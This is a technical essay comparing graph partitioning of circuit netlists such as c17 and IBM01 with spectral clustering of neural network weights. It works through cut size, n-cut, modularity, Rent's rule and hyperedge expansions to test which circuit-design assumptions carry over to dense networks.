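# Partitioning circuit netlists and partitioning neural network weights: which assumptions carry over

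## Netlists and neural networks as graphs to be partitioned

Graph partitioning divides the vertices of a graph into groups so that few edges, or only weak ones, run between groups. Chip designers rely on it because a circuit is already a kind of graph, with logic gates as vertices and wires joining them. A netlist is the list of a circuit's gates and wires. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to trained neural networks, where the vertices are neurons and the edges are the weights that connect them.

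Netlists and neural networks differ in ways that matter for partitioning. Each gate in a netlist connects to only a few wires, and a wire is either present or absent. A typical neural network consists of dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. A partitioning program will accept either input in a suitable file format and return groups, but whether those groups are meaningful depends on assumptions that people who partition circuits seldom state, because circuits mostly satisfy them.

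### What people use partitions for

Chip designers partition a circuit to keep wiring short and to get pieces that fit, and they don't need to know what each piece computes. *Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning* (Karypis, Aggarwal and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of engineers who prototype a large circuit by spreading it over hundreds of programmable chips. Each chip has a fixed number of signal pins. If more wires leave a piece than the chip has pins, the piece does not fit and the engineers have to divide the circuit further. Cutting fewer wires also helps speed. *HGNN-Part* (Tong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats a smaller cut as a sign of smaller delays between the parts of a design.

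An analyst who reverse engineers a finished chip recovers a flat netlist, in which the gates are no longer grouped into the designer's modules, and has to partition it to find those modules again. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, lists partitioning as the first of four steps. In the other three, the analyst works out what each module does, reconstructs the algorithm and interprets it in context. Several of the surveyed methods assume that gates connect more densely within a module than across its boundary. On a test circuit whose design is public, the analyst can compare the recovered groups with the designer's modules.

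The hope is similar for neural networks. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network, so that a person could study each group separately and then combine the findings. This is closer to reverse engineering than to chip layout, except that the weights come from training, so there is no designer's list of modules to check the groups against.

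### A circuit as a hypergraph

Bryan (1988), in *The ISCAS '85 benchmark circuits and netlist format*, uses a very small circuit, c17, to explain a file format. It has five inputs, two outputs and six NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1). In BENCH, a more compact text format, the USC SPORT Lab describes the gates in six lines, one for each gate and the two signals it reads:

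| Gate | Reads | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | inputs 1 and 3 | gate 22 |
| 11 | inputs 3 and 6 | gates 16 and 19 |
| 16 | input 2, gate 11 | gates 22 and 23 |
| 19 | gate 11, input 7 | gate 23 |
| 22 | gates 10 and 16 | first output |
| 23 | gates 16 and 19 | second output |

A net is one wire together with the gate that drives it and all the gates that read it. Gate 11 has a fanout of 2, meaning that two gates read its output, so its net joins three gates. An edge of an ordinary graph joins only two vertices, but an edge of a hypergraph, called a hyperedge, can join any number. A netlist is usually represented as a hypergraph in which each gate (chip designers call it a cell) is a vertex and each net is a hyperedge. Each connection between a gate and a net is called a pin.

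To keep the example small, take only the six gates as vertices and leave out the circuit's external terminals. Nets that then touch a single gate can go too, because no partition can cut them. Five nets with 12 pins remain. In the drawing below, each row is a net and each dot a pin:

| | 10 | 11 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net 3 | ● | ● | | | | |
| Net 10 | ● | | ● | | | |
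| Net 11 | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Net 16 | | | ● | ● | | ● |
| Net 19 | | | | | ● | ● |

As a data structure this is a list of five sets:

```
net 3  : {10, 11}
net 10 : {10, 22}
net 11 : {11, 16, 19}
net 16 : {16, 22, 23}
net 19 : {19, 23}
```

Net 3 comes from an external input, so both of its gates read from it. In the other four nets, the driving gate has the same number as the net.

### The partitioning problem

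Schlag, Heuer and colleagues (2021), in *High-Quality Hypergraph Partitioning*, the paper that describes the partitioner KaHyPar, give the standard formulation. A k-way partition divides the vertex set V into k non-empty groups V₁, …, Vₖ, with every vertex in exactly one group. Each vertex has a weight c, which might be a gate's area or simply 1, and each net e has a positive weight ω(e). The balance constraint limits how large a group may grow:

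c(Vᵢ) ≤ (1 + ε) · ⌈c(V) / k⌉ for every group i

Here c of a set is the total weight of its vertices, ε is the permitted imbalance and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Among the partitions that satisfy the constraint, the partitioner looks for one with a small cut size:

cut size = sum of ω(e) over all nets e with vertices in more than one group

With all weights equal to 1, the cut size is the number of cut nets. There are ten ways to divide c17's six gates into two groups of three. The best puts gates 10, 11 and 22 on one side and gates 16, 19 and 23 on the other, and cuts two nets, 11 and 16. The columns in the drawing follow this split, so those two nets are the only rows with dots in both the left three and the right three columns. The worst splits cut all five nets.

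When there are more than two groups, one may want to give more weight to nets that reach many of them. The connectivity metric does this by multiplying ω(e) by λ(e) − 1, where λ(e) is the number of groups the net touches. With the groups {10, 11}, {16, 22} and {19, 23}, three nets are cut, so the cut size is 3. Net 11 touches all three groups and counts twice, so the connectivity metric is 4. The two measures are equal when there are only two groups.

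Ten splits are few enough to check by hand, but a real circuit has far too many to check them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Partitioners therefore use heuristics, most of which shrink the hypergraph, split the small version and improve the split while expanding it again.

### A neural network as a weighted graph

Now take a network with two inputs (x1, x2), three hidden neurons (h1, h2, h3) and two outputs (y1, y2). Each hidden or output neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its connections, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Every connection in this network has a hidden neuron at one end, so three rows hold all 12 weights. The values are invented for illustration:

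| | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| h2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| h3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Filan and colleagues turn such a network into an undirected graph by a simple rule. Each neuron becomes a vertex, including the inputs and outputs, and each connection becomes an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The biases drop out, and so does the direction in which signals travel. The resulting data structure is a symmetric table, the adjacency matrix A:

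```
      x1   x2   h1   h2   h3   y1   y2
x1     0    0  0.9  0.8  0.1    0    0
x2     0    0  0.1  0.2  1.0    0    0
h1   0.9  0.1    0    0    0  0.7  0.2
h2   0.8  0.2    0    0    0  0.6  0.1
h3   0.1  1.0    0    0    0  0.1  1.2
y1     0    0  0.7  0.6  0.1    0    0
y2     0    0  0.2  0.1  1.2    0    0
```

Counting cut edges would be of little use here, since every neuron has an edge to every neuron in the next layer and most ways of grouping them cut many edges. What matters is how much weight the cut edges carry, and how that compares with the weight inside the groups. The degree of a neuron is the sum of its row in A. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. Writing W(X, rest) for the total weight of edges that leave group X, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

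n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

Lower values mean better-separated groups. Dividing by the volume penalizes splitting off a single weakly attached neuron. A neuron alone in its group has no edge to itself, so all of its edge weight leaves the group and its term in the sum is 1, the maximum for any group.

In the example, x1, h1, h2 and y1 share the heavy edges 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while x2, h3 and y2 share 1.0 and 1.2. Take these as the two groups. The six edges between them have a total weight of 0.8, which is the cut size. The first group has volume 6.8 and the second 5.2, so

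n-cut = 0.8 / 6.8 + 0.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.271

Filan and colleagues explain in their appendix how to interpret n-cut as a probability. If we choose one of the k groups at random, then choose one of the edge ends attached to it with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the probability that the edge leaves the group is n-cut divided by k, which here is about 0.14.

The n-cut extends to hypergraphs if the numerator counts cut nets and a gate's degree is the number of nets it belongs to. Tong and colleagues train their partitioner on a version of this quantity. Every gate in c17 belongs to two nets, so each group of three has volume 6, and the best split has an n-cut of 2/6 + 2/6 ≈ 0.67. The neural network's lower value of 0.271 doesn't show that it is more modular than c17, because the circuit's n-cut counts wires, while the network's adds up the magnitudes of weights I picked to make the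 groups visible.

Modularity is the other common score. It takes the share of edge weight that lies inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect in a random graph with the same degrees. With m for the total edge weight and W(X, X) for the weight of the edges inside X, each counted once:

modularity = sum over groups of [ W(Xᵢ, Xᵢ) / m − (vol(Xᵢ) / 2m)² ]

Higher modularity is better. The example has m = 6.0, of which 5.2 lies inside the two groups, a share of 0.867. The expected share is 0.509, so the modularity is about 0.36. Circuit partitioners also use modularity. KaHyPar, for example, runs a modularity-based clustering before partitioning and then merges only vertices in the same cluster.

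### Spectral clustering

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is also NP-hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) is the standard introduction. The method assigns each vertex a number and gives each edge a penalty equal to its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A division into two groups uses only two different numbers, and a good division has a small penalty because few heavy edges join unequal numbers. Searching over all two-valued assignments is hard, but if the vertices may take any real numbers, the search becomes an eigenvalue problem, Lu = λDu, which standard linear algebra software can solve. Here D is the diagonal matrix of degrees and L = D − A is the graph Laplacian. For k groups, the algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which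 give every vertex k coordinates, and then uses k-means to group vertices whose coordinates are close together.

On the 2-3-2 network, the first eigenvector is constant and carries no information about the groups. The second, scaled so that its largest entry has magnitude 1, assigns 0.78 to x1, 0.68 to h1, 0.65 to h2 and 0.74 to y1, and −0.84 to x2, −1.00 to h3 and −0.90 to y2. The signs recover the two groups. The second eigenvalue is about 0.263. No two-group division can have a lower n-cut, because the relaxed problem includes every such division as a special case. The groups above have an n-cut of 0.271, so they are close to the best possible. On larger graphs, the final k-means step is not guaranteed to come this close to the optimum.

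### The circuit and the network used throughout

IBM01 is the smallest circuit in the ISPD98 benchmark suite, which researchers still use to compare partitioners. It has 12,752 cells and 14,111 nets, and *Properties of ISPD98 Hypergraphs* lists 50,566 pins. A typical task is to divide it into two nearly equal halves while cutting as few nets as possible, but papers define "nearly equal" differently. With ε set to 2%, the formula of Schlag and colleagues allows at most 6,503 cells in a group. Tong and colleagues apply their 2% to the whole circuit instead of to one half, which allows 6,631. Cut sizes from the two conventions are therefore not strictly comparable.

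The neural network is the image classifier with four hidden layers that Filan and colleagues studied. Its layers have 784, 256, 256, 256, 256 and 10 neurons, with one input for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image and one output for each of ten classes. In total it has 1,818 neurons and 399,872 weights. They trained copies on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using several training methods with five runs of each. They trained each copy for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning 90% of the weights. Pruning sets small weights to zero, which removes their edges from the graph. They measured each network before and after pruning, ignoring any neuron that had lost all its connections.

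Each measurement consisted of building the graph, running spectral clustering (usually with 12 groups), and recording the n-cut. With 12 groups, the n-cut can range from 0 to 12, and assigning neurons to equal groups at random would give about 11. Untrained networks of this shape scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

A low n-cut does not by itself show that training organized the neurons into groups, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones can be easy to divide wherever the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 shuffled controls. They made each control by randomly permuting the weights within each layer, then rebuilt the graph and clustered it again. A shuffled network has the same weights in every layer, including the zeros, but training no longer determines which neurons they connect. If the trained network has a lower n-cut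 than its shuffles, the arrangement of its weights, and not just their sizes, must help lower the n-cut.

The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the average n-cut of its shuffles. The p-value estimates how often a shuffle would have an n-cut as low as the trained network's; with 50 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/51, or just under 0.02. Many trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles, though this varied with the training method. However, shuffling also evens out the neurons' degrees, so a trained network might differ from its shuffles because some neurons have much heavier connections than others, rather than because its neurons form modules.

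### Assumptions that come with the method

Moving a partitioner from IBM01 to the classifier puts six assumptions in question:

- The input is sparse. A cell in IBM01 belongs to about four nets on average. A neuron in the classifier's first hidden layer has 1,040 connections before pruning, 784 to the inputs and 256 to the next layer.
- Each wire has one cost. A net carries a single signal, and cutting it costs the same however its gates are spread over two groups. A neuron also sends one output to many readers, but every reader applies a different weight to it, so it is unclear whether the thing to cut is the output or the individual connection.
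- Costs are non-negative and fixed before partitioning starts. Schlag and colleagues require net weights to be strictly positive. Neural network weights have signs, and taking absolute values is a choice that treats a connection of −0.8 exactly like one of 0.8.
- Nothing forces the graph into layers. In c17, gate 22 reads both gate 10, one step from the inputs, and gate 16, two steps from them. The classifier has edges only between adjacent layers. A partitioner may then return a between-layer cut, which separates early layers from late ones, when the researcher was hoping for a within-layer cut, which splits every layer so that each group runs from input to output.
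- Balance means something. Gates take up area and chips have limited room, which gives a designer a reason to limit the size of a group. There is no obvious reason why groups of neurons with different functions should be of similar size.
- Modules are denser inside than outside. Reverse engineers have some grounds for this, because people designed the circuit in modules, although Karadağ and colleagues warn that many methods in their field rest on idealized assumptions. In a trained network, whether such modules exist at all is the open question, and a partitioner will return groups either way.

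## Measure how sparse the input is

Sparsity is the easiest of the six assumptions to check because it only requires counting. The same counts can be used to work out how bad a random partition would be, which gives a first baseline for the partitioner's output.

### Connections per vertex

Caldwell, Kahng and colleagues describe typical real netlists in *Hypergraph Partitioning for VLSI CAD*. There are about as many nets as cells, and both cells and nets have 3 to 5 pins on average. A few nets are extremely large, such as the reset signal and the clock, which sets the pace for the whole circuit.

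IBM01 mostly fits this description, but it lacks the extremely large nets. According to *Properties of ISPD98 Hypergraphs*, its cells have between 1 and 39 pins, with a mean of 3.97, and its nets have between 2 and 42, with a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.34. Since no net can have fewer than two pins, a standard deviation this close to the mean implies that most nets are small and a few are much larger. A clock wire running directly to every storage element would have hundreds or thousands of pins, but the largest net in all 18 circuits of the suite has 134. The absence of such nets hardly matters for partitioning, because almost every balanced partition would cut a net with pins throughout the circuit, so the net would add 1 to almost every cut size.

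Larger circuits are no denser than smaller ones. IBM18 has 16.5 times as many cells as IBM01 but slightly fewer pins per cell (3.89). In a dense neural network, by contrast, doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of connections per neuron.

The classifier has 1,818 neurons and 399,872 connections. Each connection has two ends, so the mean degree (the number of connections per neuron, ignoring their weights) is 2 × 399,872 / 1,818, or about 440. A neuron in the first hidden layer has 1,040 connections, one in the second or third has 512, one in the fourth has 266, and an input or output neuron has 256. Half of all connections run between the inputs and the first hidden layer. Pruning 90% of the weights leaves about 39,987 connections and a mean degree of about 44, or somewhat more without the neurons that have lost all their connections.

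A cell's 3.97 pins are not directly comparable to a neuron's 440 connections, because one pin can lead to several other cells. The mean and standard deviation of net size are enough to correct for this. A net with p pins gives each of its p cells p − 1 neighbors, so summing p(p − 1) over all nets and dividing by the number of cells gives about 23 neighbors per cell. This counts a neighbor twice if two cells share two nets, so the true figure is at most about 23.

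| | IBM01 | Classifier | Classifier, 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertices | 12,752 | 1,818 | 1,818 |
| Mean fanout | 2.6 | 221 | 22 |
| Mean neighbors per vertex | at most 23 | 440 | 44 |
| Neighbors as a share of all other vertices | 0.2% | 24% | 2.4% |

The fanout of 2.6 holds if every net has one driver. The classifier figures exclude the output neurons, which feed no other neurons. A neuron in the unpruned classifier is more like a clock than an ordinary gate because it feeds every neuron in the next layer. After pruning, a neuron has only about twice as many neighbors as a cell in IBM01, but the classifier's graph is much smaller.

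### The cut of a random partition

Suppose someone assigns each cell of IBM01 to one of two halves by tossing a coin. This gives nearly equal halves, since the size of each typically strays from 6,376 by only about 56 cells. A net with p pins stays whole only if all p tosses agree, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)^p. The probability that the partition cuts the net is therefore

1 − 2^(1−p)

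This is 0.5 for a net with two pins, 0.75 for three, 0.94 for five and more than 0.99 for ten. Every net has at least two pins, so a random partition cuts on average at least half of the 14,111 nets, or 7,056. The formula flattens as p grows, so for a given mean net size the expected cut is largest when all nets are the same size. With a mean of 3.58 pins, the expected cut cannot exceed 83% of the nets.

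Published partitioners cut far fewer nets. The numbers depend on how much the halves may differ and on whether every cell has the same weight or a weight equal to its area:

| Cell weights | Permitted share per half | Nets cut | Share of all nets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48% to 52% | 201 | 1.4% | Tong and colleagues |
| Equal | 40% to 60% | 166 | 1.2% | Tong and colleagues |
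| Actual areas | 49% to 51% | 216 | 1.5% | Caldwell and colleagues |

With equal weights and the tighter limit, Tong and colleagues improve only slightly on the 203 nets cut by hMETIS, a partitioner from the 1990s. With the looser limit, hMETIS cuts 190 nets and their improvement is larger. Under both limits, the best known partitions cut fewer than one thirtieth as many nets as a random partition.

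Because the gap is so large, beating a random partition is weak evidence that a partitioner is good. Caldwell and colleagues ran several versions of the Fiduccia–Mattheyses heuristic, which improves a partition by moving one cell at a time, on IBM01 with actual cell areas. The versions differed only in details that papers often omit, such as how the program breaks ties between equally good moves. In the heuristic's simplest form, which doesn't shrink the circuit first, the worst version cut 1,909 nets on average and the best cut 607. The worst version still did several times better than a random partition, but it cut almost nine times as many nets as the best partition they found. A large cut may therefore be due to the program rather than the circuit. A partitioner should get close to the published numbers on IBM01 before anyone applies it to neural networks.

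The degree statistics are also poor predictors of the best cut. With the 48% to 52% limit, Tong and colleagues report cutting between 0.75% of nets (IBM18) and 6.0% (IBM05). IBM05's high share is not evident from its pin counts, since no cell has more than 9 pins and no net has more than 17. IBM17 has more pins per cell and larger nets on average, yet its best cut is only 1.2%.

A small cut also does not show that a graph has modules. A grid of 112 rows and 114 columns, with each vertex connected to its nearest neighbors, has 12,768 vertices and 25,310 connections. Most vertices have four connections, about the same as the number of pins on an average cell in IBM01. A straight line down the middle cuts 112 connections, or 0.44%, a smaller share than for any circuit in the suite. This small cut shows only that connections are short, because the grid has no modules. Moving the line one column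 to the left or right gives a cut of the same size, and nothing in the graph marks one position as the boundary between two parts.

### Why equal weights leave nothing to find

In a dense network with equal weights, a within-layer cut that halves every layer can't do better than chance. If two adjacent layers have a and b neurons, each group has a/2 neurons in one layer and b/2 in the other, so (a/2)(b/2) connections run from the first group to the second and the same number run the other way. The total is ab/2, half of the ab connections between the layers, regardless of which neurons are in which group. The same reasoning with 12 equal groups gives an n-cut of 11, the value for random groups mentioned earlier.

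Even with equal weights, partitioning between layers can cut fewer connections than partitioning within them. Separating the inputs and the first hidden layer from everything else cuts 65,536 connections, or 16%. But this only reproduces the existing layers. A within-layer partition has to come from differences between the weights.

Differences between weights always help a partitioner a little, even if they are random, because it can search a huge number of partitions for a lucky one. One can work out how much luck to expect. Fix one cut that halves every layer, then shuffle the weights within each layer as in the shuffle control. Each weight is now equally likely to land on a cut connection or an uncut one, so on average the cut carries half the total weight. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of random quantities, limits the probability that it carries much less. A network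 with n neurons has fewer than 2ⁿ such cuts, and adding up their probabilities covers all of them at once. In nearly every shuffle of a network the size of the classifier, every cut that halves each layer carries at least this share of the total weight:

1/2 − √(ln 2 / d), where d = 2 (Σ|w|)² / (n Σw²)

The sums run over all the weights, and the result d is an effective number of connections per neuron. It equals the mean number of connections per neuron when all the weights have the same magnitude, and it is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest, because most of the connections then add little to it. In the seven-neuron network from the previous section, the mean is 3.4 and d is 2.1. It is worth computing d before running a partitioner.

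If the classifier's weights follow the same bell curve in every layer, d is about 280 and chance alone can't bring the cut below 45%. If pruning leaves 44 connections per neuron with roughly equal weights, the limit falls to 37%. When a trained network's cut is well below the limit, shuffling its weights would almost never produce a cut that low.

But that arrangement need not consist of modules. If pruning removes every connection from half of the neurons in each layer, a cut between the connected neurons and the isolated ones crosses no edges, even if the connected half cannot be divided further. This is one reason to leave isolated neurons out of the graph and to score partitions by n-cut.

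The limit reaches zero when d is about 2.8. In a graph that sparse, the argument no longer rules out an excellent cut, even if the connections are placed at random. Each cell in a netlist has only a few pins, so the fair comparison is the best partition of a randomly rewired circuit with the same pins per cell and net sizes, rather than a random partition of the original circuit.

### Rent's rule

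All the cuts so far divide the graph in half. Rent's rule describes what happens with groups of other sizes. It relates the number of gates in a group, g, to the number of external connections the group has, T:

T = t · g^p

Here t is the average number of pins per gate and p is the Rent exponent. *Design Hierarchy Guided Multilevel Circuit Partitioning* (Cheon and Wong, 2002) describes the rule as an empirical formula for estimating how complex a circuit's wiring will be. If every pin in a group leads outside, T equals t · g and the exponent is 1. The better connected a group is internally, the lower its exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means that a group four times as large has only twice as many external connections.

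Solving for the exponent gives p = ln(T / t) / ln g, so each published cut gives an estimate of p. Half of IBM01 has 6,376 cells, and the best cut with equal weights gives it 201 external nets. With t = 3.97, p is 0.45. It is 0.52 for IBM18 and 0.62 for IBM05, and the other circuits in the suite fall between 0.45 and 0.62. Each estimate uses a single group size, while a full measurement would fit the formula to groups of many sizes.

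These exponents are also slightly low, because they ignore wires that leave the chip. Caldwell, Kahng and Markov's *Improved Algorithms for Hypergraph Bipartitioning* lists 12,506 nodes for IBM01, 246 fewer than the usual count. The missing nodes are presumably the pads that connect the circuit to the outside world. If each half of the circuit has 123 pads and each pad counts as an external connection, the exponent for IBM01 rises to 0.50.

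The exponent depends on how one chooses the groups. A random half of IBM01 has at least 7,056 external nets on average, which gives an exponent of at least 0.85. Cheon and Wong report that earlier researchers therefore used the exponent to judge partitioning algorithms.

Exponents well below 1 have two common explanations, and both probably contribute. One is design hierarchy, in which engineers build a circuit from blocks and limit the signals each block exchanges with the others. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers takes in 64 bits and a carry and puts out 32 bits and a carry, 98 signals in total. A faster adder may need several times as many gates but has the same 98 signals.

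The other explanation is that engineers keep gates that communicate close together to save wire. A square region containing g gates has sides about √g gates long. If wires only reach nearby gates, external connections come from gates near the edge of the region, so the number of connections grows in proportion to √g. In the extreme case, a square block of g vertices inside a grid has exactly 4√g external connections, so t is 4 and the exponent is 0.5.

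### The same calculation for a dense network

Neither explanation applies to an ordinary neural network. Nobody specifies the interface of a group of neurons in advance, and training doesn't penalize a connection based on which two neurons it joins. Some training methods add such a penalty or produce sparse networks in other ways, but the classifier's dense layers were trained without one.

Suppose a group contains a fraction f of the neurons in every layer, and the network has E connections in total. Of the connections between two adjacent layers, a share f · f joins two members of the group. A share f(1 − f) runs from a member to an outsider in the next layer, and another f(1 − f) runs from an outsider to a member. The group's external connections are therefore

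T = 2f(1 − f)E

For f = 1/2 this is E/2, as before. To compare it with Rent's rule, write f as g/N, where g is the number of neurons in the group and N the number in the network. Then

T = (2E/N) · g · (1 − g/N)

The factor 2E/N is the mean degree, which is 440 for the classifier. When the group is small compared with the network, the last factor is close to 1 and T is about 440g. This is Rent's rule with t = 440 and an exponent of 1. Reducing a group from 2% of every layer to 1% cuts its external connections almost in half, from 3.9% of E to 2.0%. In a circuit with an exponent of 0.5, halving a group leaves it with 71% of its external connections.

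Even in a group with a twelfth of every layer, about 150 neurons, eleven twelfths of the connection ends belong to connections that leave the group. The formula for p gives 0.90 for half the classifier, because the group is too large for us to ignore the last factor.

This calculation counts individual connections. If it counted signals instead, as one counts nets in a circuit, T would not depend on the group's size. Every neuron before the output layer sends its signal to the whole next layer, so the signal crosses the boundary of any group that has some but not all of the neurons in each layer.

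Pruning at random would divide t by ten but leave the exponent at 1, since every group would lose about the same proportion of its internal and external connections. A partitioner could look for groups that happened to lose more external ones, but with 44 equal connections per neuron, the 37% limit means that the best half would still have an exponent of about 0.86, compared with 0.45 for IBM01. Pruning brings the exponent down to circuit levels only if the remaining connections are mostly within groups.

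To include the weights, replace T by the total weight leaving a group X and t by the average weighted degree of its members. The exponent becomes

p = 1 + ln(W(X, rest) / vol(X)) / ln g

The fraction inside the logarithm is the group's term in the n-cut, so the n-cuts measured on trained networks also give information about exponents if one knows the group sizes.

### What the exponent can show about modules

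If even the best groups have exponents near 1 at every size, the graph has no modules in the sense used here, because no group keeps most of its connections inside. A low exponent is weaker evidence of modules, since the grid has none and its exponent is 0.5, close to those of the IBM circuits. Rent's rule describes how external connections grow with group size, and short wires alone can explain slow growth.

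Comparing groups of similar size within one graph is more informative. In the grid, all square blocks of the same size away from the edges have the same exponent. If a network has modules, some groups should have much lower exponents than others, and adding or removing a few vertices should raise those groups' exponents.

Cheon and Wong use differences of this kind to decide which of a designer's block boundaries a partitioner should follow. They calculate an exponent for each block in the design hierarchy and compare it with the size-weighted average over all blocks. In their illustration, one group has an exponent of 0.0147 and another 0.778. When the partitioner shrinks the circuit, it at first merges cells only within blocks with below-average exponents, and it ignores the boundaries of the others. On industrial designs with up to 1.8 million cells, the method found better partitions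 than hMETIS, and its results varied less from run to run than those of hMETIS.

They needed this selection because engineers divide a design by function, and some of the resulting blocks have more connections to the rest of the circuit than within themselves. A group of neurons could likewise share a function while most of its connections lead outside the group, and minimizing the cut would not favor keeping such a group together.

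## Decide between hyperedges and pairwise edges

So far we have modeled the circuit's wires as nets and the neural network's connections as separate edges. We could also model the network with one hyperedge for each neuron's output, or the circuit with ordinary edges between pairs of gates. The choice determines what a partitioner counts as a crossing.

### One wire, many readers

In c17, gate 11 drives gates 16 and 19. If gate 11 is on the left and gates 16 and 19 are on the right, one wire crosses the boundary and branches on the other side. The second gate adds no crossing because both gates receive the same signal.

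Now join each driver to each of its readers with an ordinary edge. Net 3 has its driver outside the drawing, so it becomes an edge between its two readers, gates 10 and 11. This gives seven edges, and no division into two groups of three cuts fewer than three of them. Three divisions reach that minimum:

| Left group | Edges cut | Nets cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 22 | 3 | 2 |
| 10, 16, 22 | 3 | 3 |
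| 10, 11, 19 | 3 | 3 |

A partitioner that counts edges has no reason to prefer the first division, although it needs one wire fewer than the others.

### One activation, many weights

A neuron broadcasts its output too. In the 2-3-2 network, x1 sends the same value to h1, h2 and h3, so its net would be {x1, h1, h2, h3}. But h1 multiplies the value by 0.9, h2 by −0.8 and h3 by 0.1. The connection strength therefore varies by pin, while a standard hypergraph assigns only one number to each net, the cost ω(e). Separating h3 from the other three adds the same cost as separating h1, even though h3's weight is much smaller.

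The two groups found earlier, {x1, h1, h2, y1} and {x2, h3, y2}, have a low n-cut in the weighted graph but cut all five nets in the hypergraph.

### Every within-layer cut severs every net

The same thing happens in the classifier. Each of the 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons drives one net, which contains the driver and the whole next layer, so there are 1,808 nets. As noted under Rent's rule, such a net crosses the boundary of any group that has some but not all of the neurons in each layer. A within-layer cut therefore severs all 1,808 nets, whichever neurons it groups together.

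Weighting the nets differently doesn't help, because every within-layer cut then has the same value, the weighted sum over all nets. The connectivity metric doesn't help either. If k groups all have neurons in every layer, each net touches k groups and the total is 1,808 × (k − 1), regardless of which neurons are in which group.

The number of nets cut does depend on which layers are separated. Separating the second hidden layer from the third cuts only the 256 nets that the second layer drives, but it leaves 1,296 neurons on one side and 522 on the other. Some balanced partitions also cut few nets. One puts the first hidden layer and 653 inputs in one group and everything else in the other, with 909 neurons in each. It cuts 387 nets, 256 driven by the first hidden layer and one by each of the 131 inputs separated from that layer. No other equal split cuts fewer. A hypergraph partitioner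 applied to the dense classifier will therefore return something close to the existing layers.

Even pruning 90% of the weights may not make hyperedges informative, because a neuron still feeds about 22 others on average. Together they form a net with 23 pins, which a random split of the neurons into two halves leaves uncut about once in four million times. Hyperedges become informative only when most neurons feed very few others, or when the neurons that each one still feeds lie close together in the graph.

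### Replacing a net with ordinary edges

Many methods, including standard spectral clustering, work only on graphs. To use them on a hypergraph, one must replace each net with pairwise edges, and there are two common ways to do this.

Clique expansion joins every pair of pins in a net. Bustany, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *K-SpecPart*, give each edge in the clique of a net with p pins the weight 1/(p − 1). If a partition puts a of the pins on one side and p − a on the other, it cuts a(p − a) edges, so the cost of the net is

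clique cost = ω(e) · a(p − a) / (p − 1)

Star expansion adds a new vertex for the net and joins it to each pin with an edge of weight ω(e). The new vertex can go on whichever side has more of the pins, so

star cost = ω(e) · min(a, p − a)

In both cases the correct cost is ω(e) for any split. The table below shows the costs for the four-pin net of x1 with ω(e) = 1. The last column shows the cost in Filan and colleagues' weighted graph.

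| Split of the net | Hyperedge | Clique | Star | Weighted edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 from the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| h1 from the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| x1 and h1 from h2 and h3 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.9 |
| x1 and h3 from h1 and h2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.7 |

Both expansions give an even split a higher cut weight than splitting off one pin. That is wrong for a wire, and the error grows with the size of the net. For the 42-pin net in IBM01, an even split has a cut weight of 10.8 in the clique expansion and 21 in the star expansion. Neither expansion distinguishes h1 from h3, because the cut weight depends only on how many pins are on each side.

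Small nets don't have this problem. Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Hypergraph Cuts with General Splitting Functions* that a three-pin net can only split between two groups one way, two pins against one, so both expansions reproduce its cost exactly. No net in the c17 drawing has more than three pins, so its clique graph gives the correct costs for two groups, including the 2, 3 and 3 that the driver-to-reader edges missed. With three groups, the costs can differ. A three-pin net with each pin in a different group has a clique cost of 1.5, while its cut size is 1 and its connectivity metric is 2.

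The expansions also differ in size. A star has one edge per pin and one extra vertex per net, so IBM01 becomes a graph with 50,566 edges and 14,111 extra vertices. A clique on a net with p pins has p(p − 1)/2 edges and no extra vertices. For IBM01 this gives about 144,000 edges, estimated from the mean and standard deviation of its net sizes, before merging edges that join the same two cells. Bustany and colleagues avoid storing the clique graph, because computing eigenvectors only requires multiplying its Laplacian by a vector, and their program does that directly from the nets.

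On the dense classifier, the clique expansion would produce 51 million edges before merging and about 530,000 after. The edge weights are a bigger problem than the edge count. Any two neurons in the first hidden layer read the same 784 inputs, so they share 784 nets, and their merged edge has weight 784/256, or about 3.1. An input and a hidden neuron share only one net, so the edge between them has weight 1/256. The graph therefore ties neurons in the same layer, which aren't connected to each other, far more tightly than it ties neurons to the ones they feed.

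This makes a partitioner favor cuts between layers even more strongly. The table below compares the cut between the second and third hidden layers with a cut that halves every layer. Each cut connection or net counts as 1.

| Representation | Between layers | Within layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge per connection | 65,536 | 199,936 | 3 |
| Hyperedges | 256 | 1,808 | 7 |
| Clique expansion | 256 | 100,872 | 394 |
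| Star expansion | 256 | 199,936 | 781 |

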